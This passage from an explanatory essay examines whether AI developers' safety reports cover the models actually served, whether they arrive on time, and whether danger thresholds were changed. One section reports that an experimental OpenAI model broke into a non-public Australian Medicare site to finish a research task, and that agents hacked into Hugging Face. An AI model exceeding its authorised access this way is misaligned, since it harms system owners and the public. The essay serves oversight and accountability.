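Soon after they published their post, a reader corrected it, pointing out that Pro versions had lacked cards since at least o3-pro in June 2025. The reader added that others had complained then, and that OpenAI had written that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, so the safety details were in o3's card. OpenAI has not said this as plainly about later Pro versions, though the reader thought its documentation implied it. On this account, a Pro version is the ordinary model plus software that runs it several times on the same question and picks the best answer. If the model is safe even when a hostile user builds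 such software around it, it should be safe when OpenAI does.

The strength of this reason depends on how the developer tested the ordinary model. Suppose Alder 4 gets into any given mock network in 15% of one-day attempts. On twenty networks, that makes three break-ins on average, below Alder's bar of five. Alder 4 Max is the same model making five attempts at each network, where one success is enough. The chance that all five fail is 0.85 to the fifth power, or 44%, so Alder 4 Max gets into 56% of the networks, or about eleven of the twenty, which is over the bar.

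The real gain would be smaller, because a model that fails once on a network will often fail again for the same reason. On a biology question, the software would also have to recognise which of its answers was right. Still, if Alder gave the ordinary model only one attempt, the card understates what Alder 4 Max can do. If Alder gave it five or more attempts and counted the best, the card already covers most of the difference. Whether a sibling model's report is good enough can therefore depend on the number of attempts, which developers sometimes mention only in a note under a table.

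In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI explained that it had also put the Pro version through its biology tests, because running the model in parallel could raise some scores and GPT-5 Thinking was close to the "High" threshold for biology. It may have done the same privately for GPT-5.4 Pro. Since it had thought the check worth making for GPT-5, it could have said in the GPT-5.4 card whether it had repeated it.

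The state laws probably don't require a separate report for software that runs an unchanged model several times, because such software is arguably neither a new model nor a substantially modified one.

### A report on a predecessor

Google's Deep Think is a mode of Gemini that, like OpenAI's Pro versions, uses much more computing power on each question. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google had already evaluated and reported on. Google has committed in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

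The Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and is strongly critical of the companies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had also run additional safety evaluations that confirmed the model was safe to launch, but it did not publish them. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on that model before Google announced it.

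That is an inference, and comparing 84.6% with 31.1% slightly overstates the evidence for it, because some of the gap comes from the mode. Google had reported 45.1% for the earlier Deep Think of November 2025, which also ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The scores still fit the new model much better than the old one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% in ordinary use, so reaching 84.6% by thinking longer would not be surprising, whereas 45.1% to 84.6% would be a remarkable jump for the same model in the same mode.

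If the inference is right, Google's first answer was wrong, and its customers used a new frontier model for a week while the only published evaluations described the previous one. California's rule on transparency reports had been in force for six weeks by then and would have applied if the new model's training exceeded the rule's computing threshold.

If the inference is wrong and Deep Think did run on Gemini 3 Pro, Google still had to address a material increase in performance. Its second answer suggests that it evaluated the update, which may be all its framework requires. But Google gave no score, list of tests or version name, so nobody outside the company can check that answer. A score on abstract puzzles doesn't measure danger, and the updated Deep Think may have been hardly better than its predecessor at anything harmful. A table of old and new results on the dangerous-capability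 tests would have shown whether it was much better.

### How often the report is missing

These cases became known because critics were watching a few American companies closely. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, did a much broader count for Chinese developers. It looked for safety results for 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. A result counted only if the developer had published it and a reader could match it to a specific version of a model. Results on harmful answers, attempts to get round restrictions, privacy, refusals and dangerous capabilities were eligible. Reuters reported the main figures, and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) repeats them. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article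 on the same study, gives more detail.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result that matches the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Such a result only after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| No published safety result | 813 | 94.9% |

The counts do not quite add up. The two timing groups, of nine and 16, cover only 25 of the 31 matched releases, so the timing of the other six is not given. Another 13 releases belong neither to the 31 with matched safety results nor to the 813 with no results at all. Perhaps those 13 had safety results that SemiAnalysis could not tie to one version, but neither account explains them.

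The matched results were also often limited. Antipov reports that only four of the nine available by launch dealt with the model's behaviour. Three documents included tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to having a proper assessment of this kind. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu AI. Among models that reason at length before answering, which are improving fastest, 93% of releases had no published result.

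To reach 857 releases from nine companies in under six years, the count must treat many sizes and variants of the same model as separate releases, and a small model from 2021 hardly needed a test for help with weapons. SemiAnalysis did not count American releases on the same terms, which would have included GPT-4.1 and the Pro versions, so its figures don't show how far the Chinese developers lag behind. The share for each company's best model in each year would be more useful than the share for all 857. It would probably be higher, though the 93% for reasoning models suggests not by much.

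Developers may also have run tests without publishing the results. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the model's system card did not mention any safety testing before release, but allowed that DeepSeek might have done some privately. Some Chinese models are known to go through safety tests whose results outsiders can't match to a model. CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government, evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the institute has identified serious risks in its tests but has anonymized most of the results it reports.

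When almost no developers publish reports, a missing report is almost no evidence that a model is dangerous. In the earlier example where Alder withheld half of its worrying results, a missing report would raise the chance of danger by less than half a percentage point if 95% of reports were missing for innocent reasons. A reader who wants to know about a Chinese model will usually have to rely on outside tests.

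V3.2 also shows why the existence of a card is a poor test on its own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models whose files anyone can download. Of these, 498 had a model card, but only 376 had any section or field on safety. Many of those safety sections contained only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no test or result behind it. How much a card covered depended mainly on which company had written it, and models with more downloads did not have more thorough cards.

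### When the name stays and the model changes

Developers can update a model without changing its name, so a report that was accurate on release day may not describe the model in use a few months later. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users too much. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, and the system card available that week dated from August 2024.

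A developer can change the served model, meaning the model and surrounding software that users reach on a given day, by training the model further or compressing it, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run. The developer can also, without changing the model itself, rewrite the instructions it receives before every conversation, adjust the filter that blocks dangerous requests, or send some questions to a smaller model. Any of these changes can alter how often the product refuses harmful requests.

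Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined how well outsiders can follow such changes. They define a "silent update" as a change that materially affects what users get and that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and a date. They studied nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Before scoring, they fixed 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, on topics such as version names, change logs, notice before a model is retired, and the links between safety evaluations and versions. One researcher scored every company using public documents and ordinary API access, recording a source and a quotation for each score, and the other checked whether the evidence supported the scores. Where all nine companies scored zero on a question, the researchers searched again for a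 counterexample.

The mean score was 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI had the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Cohere and AI21 have no chatbot comparable to the others' and could earn only 35 points, which puts Cohere slightly ahead of OpenAI in percentage terms and the mean at 45%. Not much hangs on these totals. They measure disclosure and not safety, and six of the 29 questions are about how companies retire old models. The answers to a few individual questions are more useful for judging a safety report:

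| What the company makes public | Companies, of nine |
|---|---|
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| How to request an exact version that will not change | 5 |
| Which exact version each general name currently points to | 2 |
| The exact version that its safety evaluation tested | 1, in part |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the one it evaluated | 0 |

The second and third rows concern snapshot names and aliases. A snapshot name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to one fixed version. An alias, such as gpt-5, refers to whichever version the developer currently recommends, and the developer can redirect it without customers doing anything. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat has been available since May 2024, and over nineteen months DeepSeek pointed it at a succession of models, through ten documented releases. A customer that connected its software to deepseek-chat in 2024 and never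 changed it has therefore used several different models. DeepSeek listed these updates in its release notes, so they were not silent in the strict sense. Anthropic and Google also tell their customers that the model behind an alias can change.

Aliases are useful because most customers want a new version's improvements and fixes without rewriting their software, and a version that doesn't change keeps its faults. But an alias in a safety report could refer to any of several models.

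Companies record launches and price changes much more reliably than changes in behaviour. Eight of the nine companies keep a public log, but only two flag changes that matter for safety. Chatbot users get the least information. Seven of the companies run a chatbot comparable to their API, but none states which model snapshot the chatbot uses, so a regulator who sees a chatbot do something alarming cannot tell whether the API would do the same.

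The GPT-5 system card, one of the most detailed documents that Abraham and Bucknall studied, is the clearest example of safety results that can't be matched to a model version. In the card, OpenAI reported results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but did not state which snapshot produced which results. API customers could request a specific snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07. Most readers would assume that OpenAI tested the release-day version, and they may well be right, but they can't establish it from the documents.

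Anthropic came closest to naming the tested version. It wrote in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it had run the evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can request by name. But some of the card's dangerous-capability scores are the highest that any of several internal versions reached, including versions without safeguards, so Abraham and Bucknall gave Anthropic only partial credit. This is a minor fault for a reader worried about danger. Although the highest score from a version without safeguards doesn't measure the released model, it is more likely to overstate that model's risk than to understate it.

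No company passed the last test in the table. An API's reply usually includes a model name, but users have to trust the company that the name is accurate. No public information shows that the model, instructions and filters in use are the same as during the evaluation. Outsiders could run their own tests to look for differences, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly discourage it. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score, forbids it outright.

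The result of zero out of nine comes from a very strict test. A company could fail it while serving exactly the model it had evaluated, and Abraham and Bucknall treat a low score as a lack of public proof, not as a sign of misconduct. With closed models, they cannot tell whether a change in behaviour under a fixed name comes from the model or from the software around it. They concede other limits. Only one person did the scoring, so it is unknown how far a second scorer would have agreed, and the other writer's check only partly makes up for this. The scores cover a single period, and companies revise their documents frequently. Meta's API was open only to selected users for part of the study, which may have lowered its score. The paper is also inconsistent on whether companies document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, as the text gives four companies and the score beside it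 gives three. These problems do little to weaken the main finding, because anyone can refute a zero by pointing to one company that offers the missing proof.

### What a reader can check, and what would be enough

A reader with a browser and an hour to spare can settle most of this for a single release.

1. Write down the exact name in the announcement, including words such as "Pro" or "Deep Think", along with the date and how people reach the model.
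2. Find the safety report on the developer's own site and search inside it for that name. A mention in the introduction is not enough. The name should appear beside results, and some of those should come from dangerous-capability evaluations.
3. If the results belong to a sibling or a predecessor, look for the developer's reason. Then compare the two models' general scores in the announcement, and check how many attempts and which tools the tested model had.
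4. If the developer refers to tests it has not published, record that as a claim and not as a result.
5. If the model has been out for some time, read the log of changes and find out whether the name is an alias. Anyone using the API should request a snapshot and keep the name that comes back with each reply.
6. Save a dated copy of the report and the announcement, because developers revise both.

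The last step matters more than it may seem. Mahajan and a co-author could quote OpenAI's reason for testing GPT-5's Pro version because the card was still available, and arguments about Grok 4 depend on what xAI had on its website in July 2025.

Demanding two hundred pages for every variant would be unreasonable. For GPT-4.1, a page or two would have been enough, with results on refusals and trickery and a few scores showing that the model was no better than o3 at anything dangerous. A Pro version needs its own results on the tests where extra attempts help most, or a statement that the developer gave the ordinary model at least as many attempts. For the Deep Think update, Google could have published the name of the underlying model and the additional evaluations it says it ran. In each case the developer either had the information already or could have produced it for very little compared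 with the cost of training the model.

Checking that a report covers the model in use is harder after release, because companies constantly adjust filters and instructions and could not repeat every test each time. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a company's duty depend on the type of change. A large rise in ability, a marked change in refusals or a new dangerous capability would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in the model's answers would require the company to update its documents, and a change to the filters, instructions or other surrounding software would require an entry in a public log. Their numerical limits are only illustrations, and they admit that a company could tune its model to the set of questions that measures drift. But the log alone would be a large improvement, because readers could see that a filter had changed after the tests in the system card.

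Evaluators can already verify in some cases that the model being served is the one that was tested. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a hash, a short code computed from the version's files that changes if the files change. An evaluator can record the hash and check later that it is the same. A published hash would help less for a closed model such as GPT-5 or Claude, because outsiders don't have the files and would have to trust the developer to compute the hash honestly. Someone with access inside the company would have to check it for them.

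## Checking when the report appeared

A report can cover exactly the right model and still arrive too late to be much use. How late it is depends on which dates a reader compares, because developers release models in stages and often publish their reports in stages too. For a model like Alder 4, a complete record would have seven dates:

- the finding, when Alder's staff learned that the model could break into networks;
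- first internal use, when staff began using the model for their own work;
- limited access, when anyone outside the company could first use it, perhaps under a label such as "preview" or "experimental";
- general release, when Alder declared the model finished and opened it to all customers;
- the first report, with any safety information at all;
- the full report, with results from dangerous-capability evaluations;
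- each later revision of the report.

Outsiders can usually find the dates of releases and reports in announcements, change logs and archived web pages. But they normally can't learn the date of the finding or of first internal use until an inquiry or a leak reveals it.

Critics tend to judge whether a report is late by counting from the day the public first gets access to the model, while developers tend to count from general release. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after the public got access and two months before general release.

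### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 under the label "Experimental", saying it led common tests "by meaningful margins". Google published no safety report. TIME reported that within days Google had extended the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune magazine that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later it had still not appeared, and Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described its absence as an apparent breach of Google's promises. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, had told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was experimental. She said Google would gather users' comments, improve the model and publish a card when it launched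 the production version. Google published a card before that launch and then kept changing it.

| Date in 2025 | Days since public access | Document | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | 22 | First model card | General scores and a brief section on safety tests |
| 28 April | 34 | Card of 17 pages | Results of dangerous-capability evaluations; a mention of outside testers, without names |
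| 9 May | 45 | Revised card | New hacking results for an updated model; corrected results for the March model |
| June | About 90 | Longer technical report | An account of the whole model family; outside testers still unnamed |

*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that the first card was six pages long, while TIME reported eight. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". For example, it had no results on whether someone could trick the model into helping with a biological weapon.

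The most important news came on 28 April, when Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed its alert threshold for helping hackers. Google's framework sets each alert threshold well below the matching danger threshold, as an early warning. The danger threshold here is help that cuts the cost of a major cyberattack to a tenth or less. Google found that the model had not reached this threshold, since it failed most of the hardest challenges. But Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach it, so it planned to test more often and speed up its safeguards. Banks and hospitals could have used this warning to prepare, but they got it almost five weeks after the model went on sale.

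This account of the alert comes from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) as it stood on 9 May. Google marked the May additions as updates, and the alert is not marked, so it almost certainly dates from April. The May additions concern a new version of the model, named for the date 6 May. Google repeated some of its hacking tests on this version, which solved 13 of 28 medium challenges, up from 11, and 4 of 12 hard ones, the same as before. Google ran no new tests for weapons, AI research or deception and relied on the March model's results.

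Google also corrected the March model's score on AI research and replaced its deception results with results from newer versions of the tests. Two people who quote "the Gemini 2.5 Pro card" may therefore give different figures for the same model, and both may be right. The names add to the confusion, because "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" meant the March model in April and the new model in May. Google renamed the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" in May, but some older passages still use the old name.

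### Whether Google had finished testing

Bankston saw two possible explanations for the thin first card. Google might have released the model before finishing its safety tests, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until general release. The documents don't show which is right, but they make the first more plausible than Google's statements suggest.

The spokesperson said Google's testing before release included "development evaluations and assurance evaluations". In the card, these are mostly checks on how the model behaves, such as whether it produces hate speech or content that endangers children. Google describes the tests for weapons and hacking separately, under its framework, and gives no date for any of them. According to the card, the internal council that approved the release had reviewed data from the assurance evaluations.

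Google also wrote that its tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach the danger thresholds. The alert system is designed to allow this reasoning, because Google sets each alert low enough that if one model stays below it, later models should be safe until the next regular round of tests. Google could therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing the new hacking tests without breaking its own rules. If it did, the public already had the model when Google learned that it had crossed an alert. Google could settle the question by publishing the dates of the tests.

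### The lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that they wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders that tested each model, with the dates. They also wrote that calling a publicly available model "experimental" did not release Google from its obligations.

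Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outsiders rigorously checked its models "as part of our development process". It said these outsiders included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google told TIME that it gave the institute the model only after its release on 25 March, although most readers would take the reply to mean that the institute had tested it before launch. Five months after the release, Google also named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

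The wording of the promises favours Google on timing, because neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul ones set a deadline for publishing a report. Even the campaign group PauseAI's background paper, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment.

The paper makes a stronger case about Google's promise to explain what part outsiders, including governments, played in judging the risks. In April Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model, and PauseAI found no names in any of the documents Google published up to June. Google could have kept this promise with one sentence, even one saying that no government had tested the model yet. It answered in August, after the preview had ended and two months after the final version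 went on sale.

### What a preview label excuses

A developer can reasonably argue for reporting later on a preview. If only a few people can use a model, it can do less harm, the developer can withdraw it easily, and those users' experience may improve both the model and the report. The argument depends on how many people use the model and how easily the developer can cut off access, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's label changed neither. A developer can also release a preview without delaying the report. OpenAI (2025) released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" that February and published the system card on the same day.

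OpenAI had been slower earlier that month with Deep Research, a tool that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a long report. It launched Deep Research on 2 February 2025 for customers on its $200-a-month Pro plan. The next day it added a note to its launch announcement, *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025), saying that it had rated the underlying model "Medium" risk and would publish a system card when it opened the tool to the cheaper Plus plan. It did both on 25 February, as Willison (2025) recorded that day. The delay was 23 days (TIME counts 22), a day longer than Google's.

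Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, complained in *We're in Deep Research* that OpenAI was treating a limited release as if it didn't really count. He suspected the company had rushed the launch to draw attention away from DeepSeek's R1 model, but acknowledged that nothing confirmed this.

OpenAI still handled the delay better than Google did. It gave readers a risk rating within a day, said what event would prompt the card's release, and followed through. OpenAI also wrote in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that it had used the delay for further human and automated testing.

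But only the card included the fact that Deep Research was the first model OpenAI had rated medium risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI had already rated its earlier o1 model medium overall, so a reader of the note would have seen no change. And a price of $200 a month discourages curious people much more than it does someone planning a crime.

Labels can still matter somewhat under California's law, because access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model doesn't count as deployment. A developer could describe a preview much as Doshi did, as a way to collect feedback and improve the model, and argue that no report was due. That argument would be weak for a product with hundreds of millions of users but fairly good for a trial with a few hundred invited testers.

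A developer that never reports on previews also gets the same cover for a bad result as one that is routinely late.

### Later releases

Google did better with its next flagship. It launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's list of all its cards, gives the same date for the card's latest update. The card must have been online by the end of that day, six weeks before California's deadline took effect. The launch and update dates for Gemini 3.1 Pro also match, both being 19 February 2026.

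The list is misleading for older models because it gives only the date of the latest version of each card. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is 27 June 2025. A reader who mistook this for the first publication date would think the card was three months late instead of three weeks, and would not see that there were versions in April and May. Archived copies of the page are the only good evidence of what Google had published and when.

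In 2026 developers have been less punctual in publishing safety results for variants than for flagship models. Google published no new evaluations with its Deep Think update in February, and OpenAI published none for GPT-5.4 Pro in March. Chinese developers are much further behind. Only nine of the 857 releases that SemiAnalysis counted had matching safety results by launch day.

### When OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach

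A developer may also be late in reporting harm that its model has already done. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into a website that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to OpenAI's account, quoted at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model was for internal use only and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had asked it to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it got into the non-public part of the site, ran commands there and copied internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

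Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, heard about this in September. Documents the government later gave parliament show what happened in between, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in order.

| Event | Date in Australia, 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The model breaks in | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 12 August | 54 |
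| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff first see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the weakness in its site | 15 September | 88 |
| News reaches the prime minister's office | 19 September | 92 |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the gap between the breach and the notice email as 84 days, but it counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

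For the first 54 of the 83 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its model had done. It began searching billions of old test and training runs only after its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, in July. Those 54 days were a failure of monitoring, which is also worrying, but a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The delay in disclosure was the remaining 29 days, and perhaps a few more if staff found the breach before they recorded it.

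According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. It has since conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Even after the wait, its account was incomplete. OpenAI wrote in the email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys, but in the statement from later that month that Gibson quotes, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have meant different kinds of credentials, or it may have learned more in between. Either way, a short notice in August, clearly marked as provisional, would have helped the agency more.

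The site still had the weakness in September, so for four weeks OpenAI knew about a flaw in a government system that the government didn't know about. The government caused some of the later delay. OpenAI had sent its warning to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day, and the news then took more than a week to reach the prime minister's office.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) adds that Kwon promised immediate notice of any future breach and supported making such notice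 compulsory. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that his company would have given notice within days. Anthropic had not had to do so, because it had found no breaches of Australian government sites.

### Whether the reasons for delay hold up

An unfinished write-up is a good reason to delay the full report, but a poor reason to publish nothing in the meantime. Google's council must have had some evidence when it approved the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google could have published the main results on one page. OpenAI's note on Deep Research was only a few sentences long. Google's corrections in May show that early results can be wrong, but it could have marked them as provisional.

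A staged release justifies delaying the report if the first stage is small and the developer can end it. This justification doesn't apply to a model whose files anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies.

Security is the best reason to delay telling the public some things. A description of a website's security flaw helps attackers until someone fixes it, so security researchers normally tell the owner at once and everyone else later. By that standard, OpenAI was right not to announce the Medicare breach in August, but it should have told Services Australia, the only body that could repair the site. Once the government knew, its staff worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready, according to the documents in Information Age. Security is hardly a reason to leave out of a system card that a model has crossed an alert threshold.

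A correct report that arrives after release is still useful, because the developer can strengthen its filters, customers can restrict what they let the model do, and the owners of weak systems can repair them. But it arrives too late to inform the decision to release the model. So does a card published on launch day, though customers can still use it to decide whether to adopt the model. Outsiders can influence the release only if some of them see the results or the model beforehand. The UK institute might have influenced the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it received the model when people were already using it, so Google could act on the institute's findings only by changing or withdrawing the product.

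## Checking whether danger thresholds were changed or reinterpreted

When a developer reports that a model is below a danger threshold, the reader needs to know how the developer's safety framework defined that threshold at the time. Developers rewrite these frameworks often. Anthropic (2026) had listed eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy by May 2026, and a ninth took effect that July.

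### How to compare two versions

Suppose Alder raises the threshold for its "high" cyberattack level from five break-ins to ten, and its next model breaks into seven of the twenty mock networks. Alder can truthfully report that the model is below the high level, although the old threshold would have required more safeguards.

To check whether a threshold has changed, a reader has to find the old version, compare its wording with the new one, and see how close the date of the change is to the nearest model release. The reader can then imagine a model near the threshold, such as one that breaks into seven networks, and ask whether the two versions would class it differently. Many edits don't affect how any current or upcoming model would be classed, and this test helps find the few that do.

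The consequences of crossing the threshold need the same comparison. Alder could keep the threshold at five but drop a safeguard that used to follow, or announce that the threshold doesn't apply to models built for programmers. Either way, seven break-ins would no longer lead to the same precautions.

Anthropic makes this fairly easy because it keeps old versions online, several with the changes marked. For other companies, a reader may need archived copies.

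### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) describes it as the first revision since December 2023. The next day, OpenAI released o3, its most capable model until then, so it must already have had o3's test results when it published the new rules.

| | Version 1, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
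|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked, with thresholds up to "critical" | Outside the framework |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Under research, with no threshold |
| A model copying itself or resisting shutdown | Tracked, as part of "model autonomy" | Under research, with no threshold |
| Levels of risk or capability | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the old critical threshold for persuasion, which a model would have reached if it could produce content that got almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Version 2 has no category for such a model. OpenAI explains in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it now tracks only risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion doesn't meet its criteria.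 It planned to deal with persuasion by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying and by investigating misuse. Mowshowitz accepted that persuasion partly needs a society-wide response, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

The change probably did not affect whether OpenAI could release o3, because its earlier models had reached only medium for persuasion. But readers lost information, because o3's system card left out the persuasion rating that o1's had included.

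Outsiders lost more when OpenAI abolished the low and medium levels. OpenAI's reason was that these levels had played no part in how it carried out its safety work, but they had been useful to outsiders. Under version 2, for example, OpenAI could not have given Deep Research a medium rating for cybersecurity.

Two other changes sound worse in news reports than in the policy's text. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk ones with suitable precautions. But the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a very capable model if its safeguards lowered the rating to medium or below. Fortune also reported that OpenAI might release a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. The clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards when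 a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the rival. The clause still loosens the policy, because OpenAI can now lower its standard in response to another company's carelessness, but outsiders should at least learn when it does so.

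OpenAI also wrote in version 2 that it expected to revise the framework again before any of its models reached the critical level. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model, so readers of that model's safety report should check which version of the framework it cites.

### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

Google DeepMind made the opposite decision on persuasion. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The report lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks covered by version 3.0 of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which DeepMind published in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's revision. OpenAI's decision was therefore a judgement on which well-informed companies differed, rather than one required by new evidence.

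DeepMind also reworded its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the version that applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help a poorly resourced attacker with scientific procedures, and so substantially increase that attacker's ability to kill large numbers of people. Under version 3.0, a model must help "low to medium resourced actors" in set scenarios, increasing expected harm on a severe scale.

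A model near the threshold could be reclassified in either direction. A model that was useless to a lone amateur but valuable to a small, funded group would be more likely to cross the new threshold than the old one. But if a model increased an attacker's ability and DeepMind estimated that few attackers would ever use it, DeepMind could argue that the expected harm had hardly risen. Outsiders can test what a model can do much more easily than they can check an estimate of expected harm.

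### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In version 2.2 (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

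Even version 2.2 loosened the security requirements for ASL-3, Anthropic's third level of safeguards. It took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it switched on those safeguards. The revision no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders or by any insiders working for a foreign state. Previously, Anthropic had exempted only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. It argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the filters than through theft. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic published it only days before it had to meet the standard.

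The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does, and that if careful companies paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models.

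Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk. Suppose Anthropic built such a model before it could protect its files from a foreign intelligence service, and one rival with poor security was a month behind. Anthropic would have had to wait under the old promise but not under the new one, because neither condition would be met.

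Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, it made clear that it could still choose to pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it did so in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but outsiders can no longer predict when it will.

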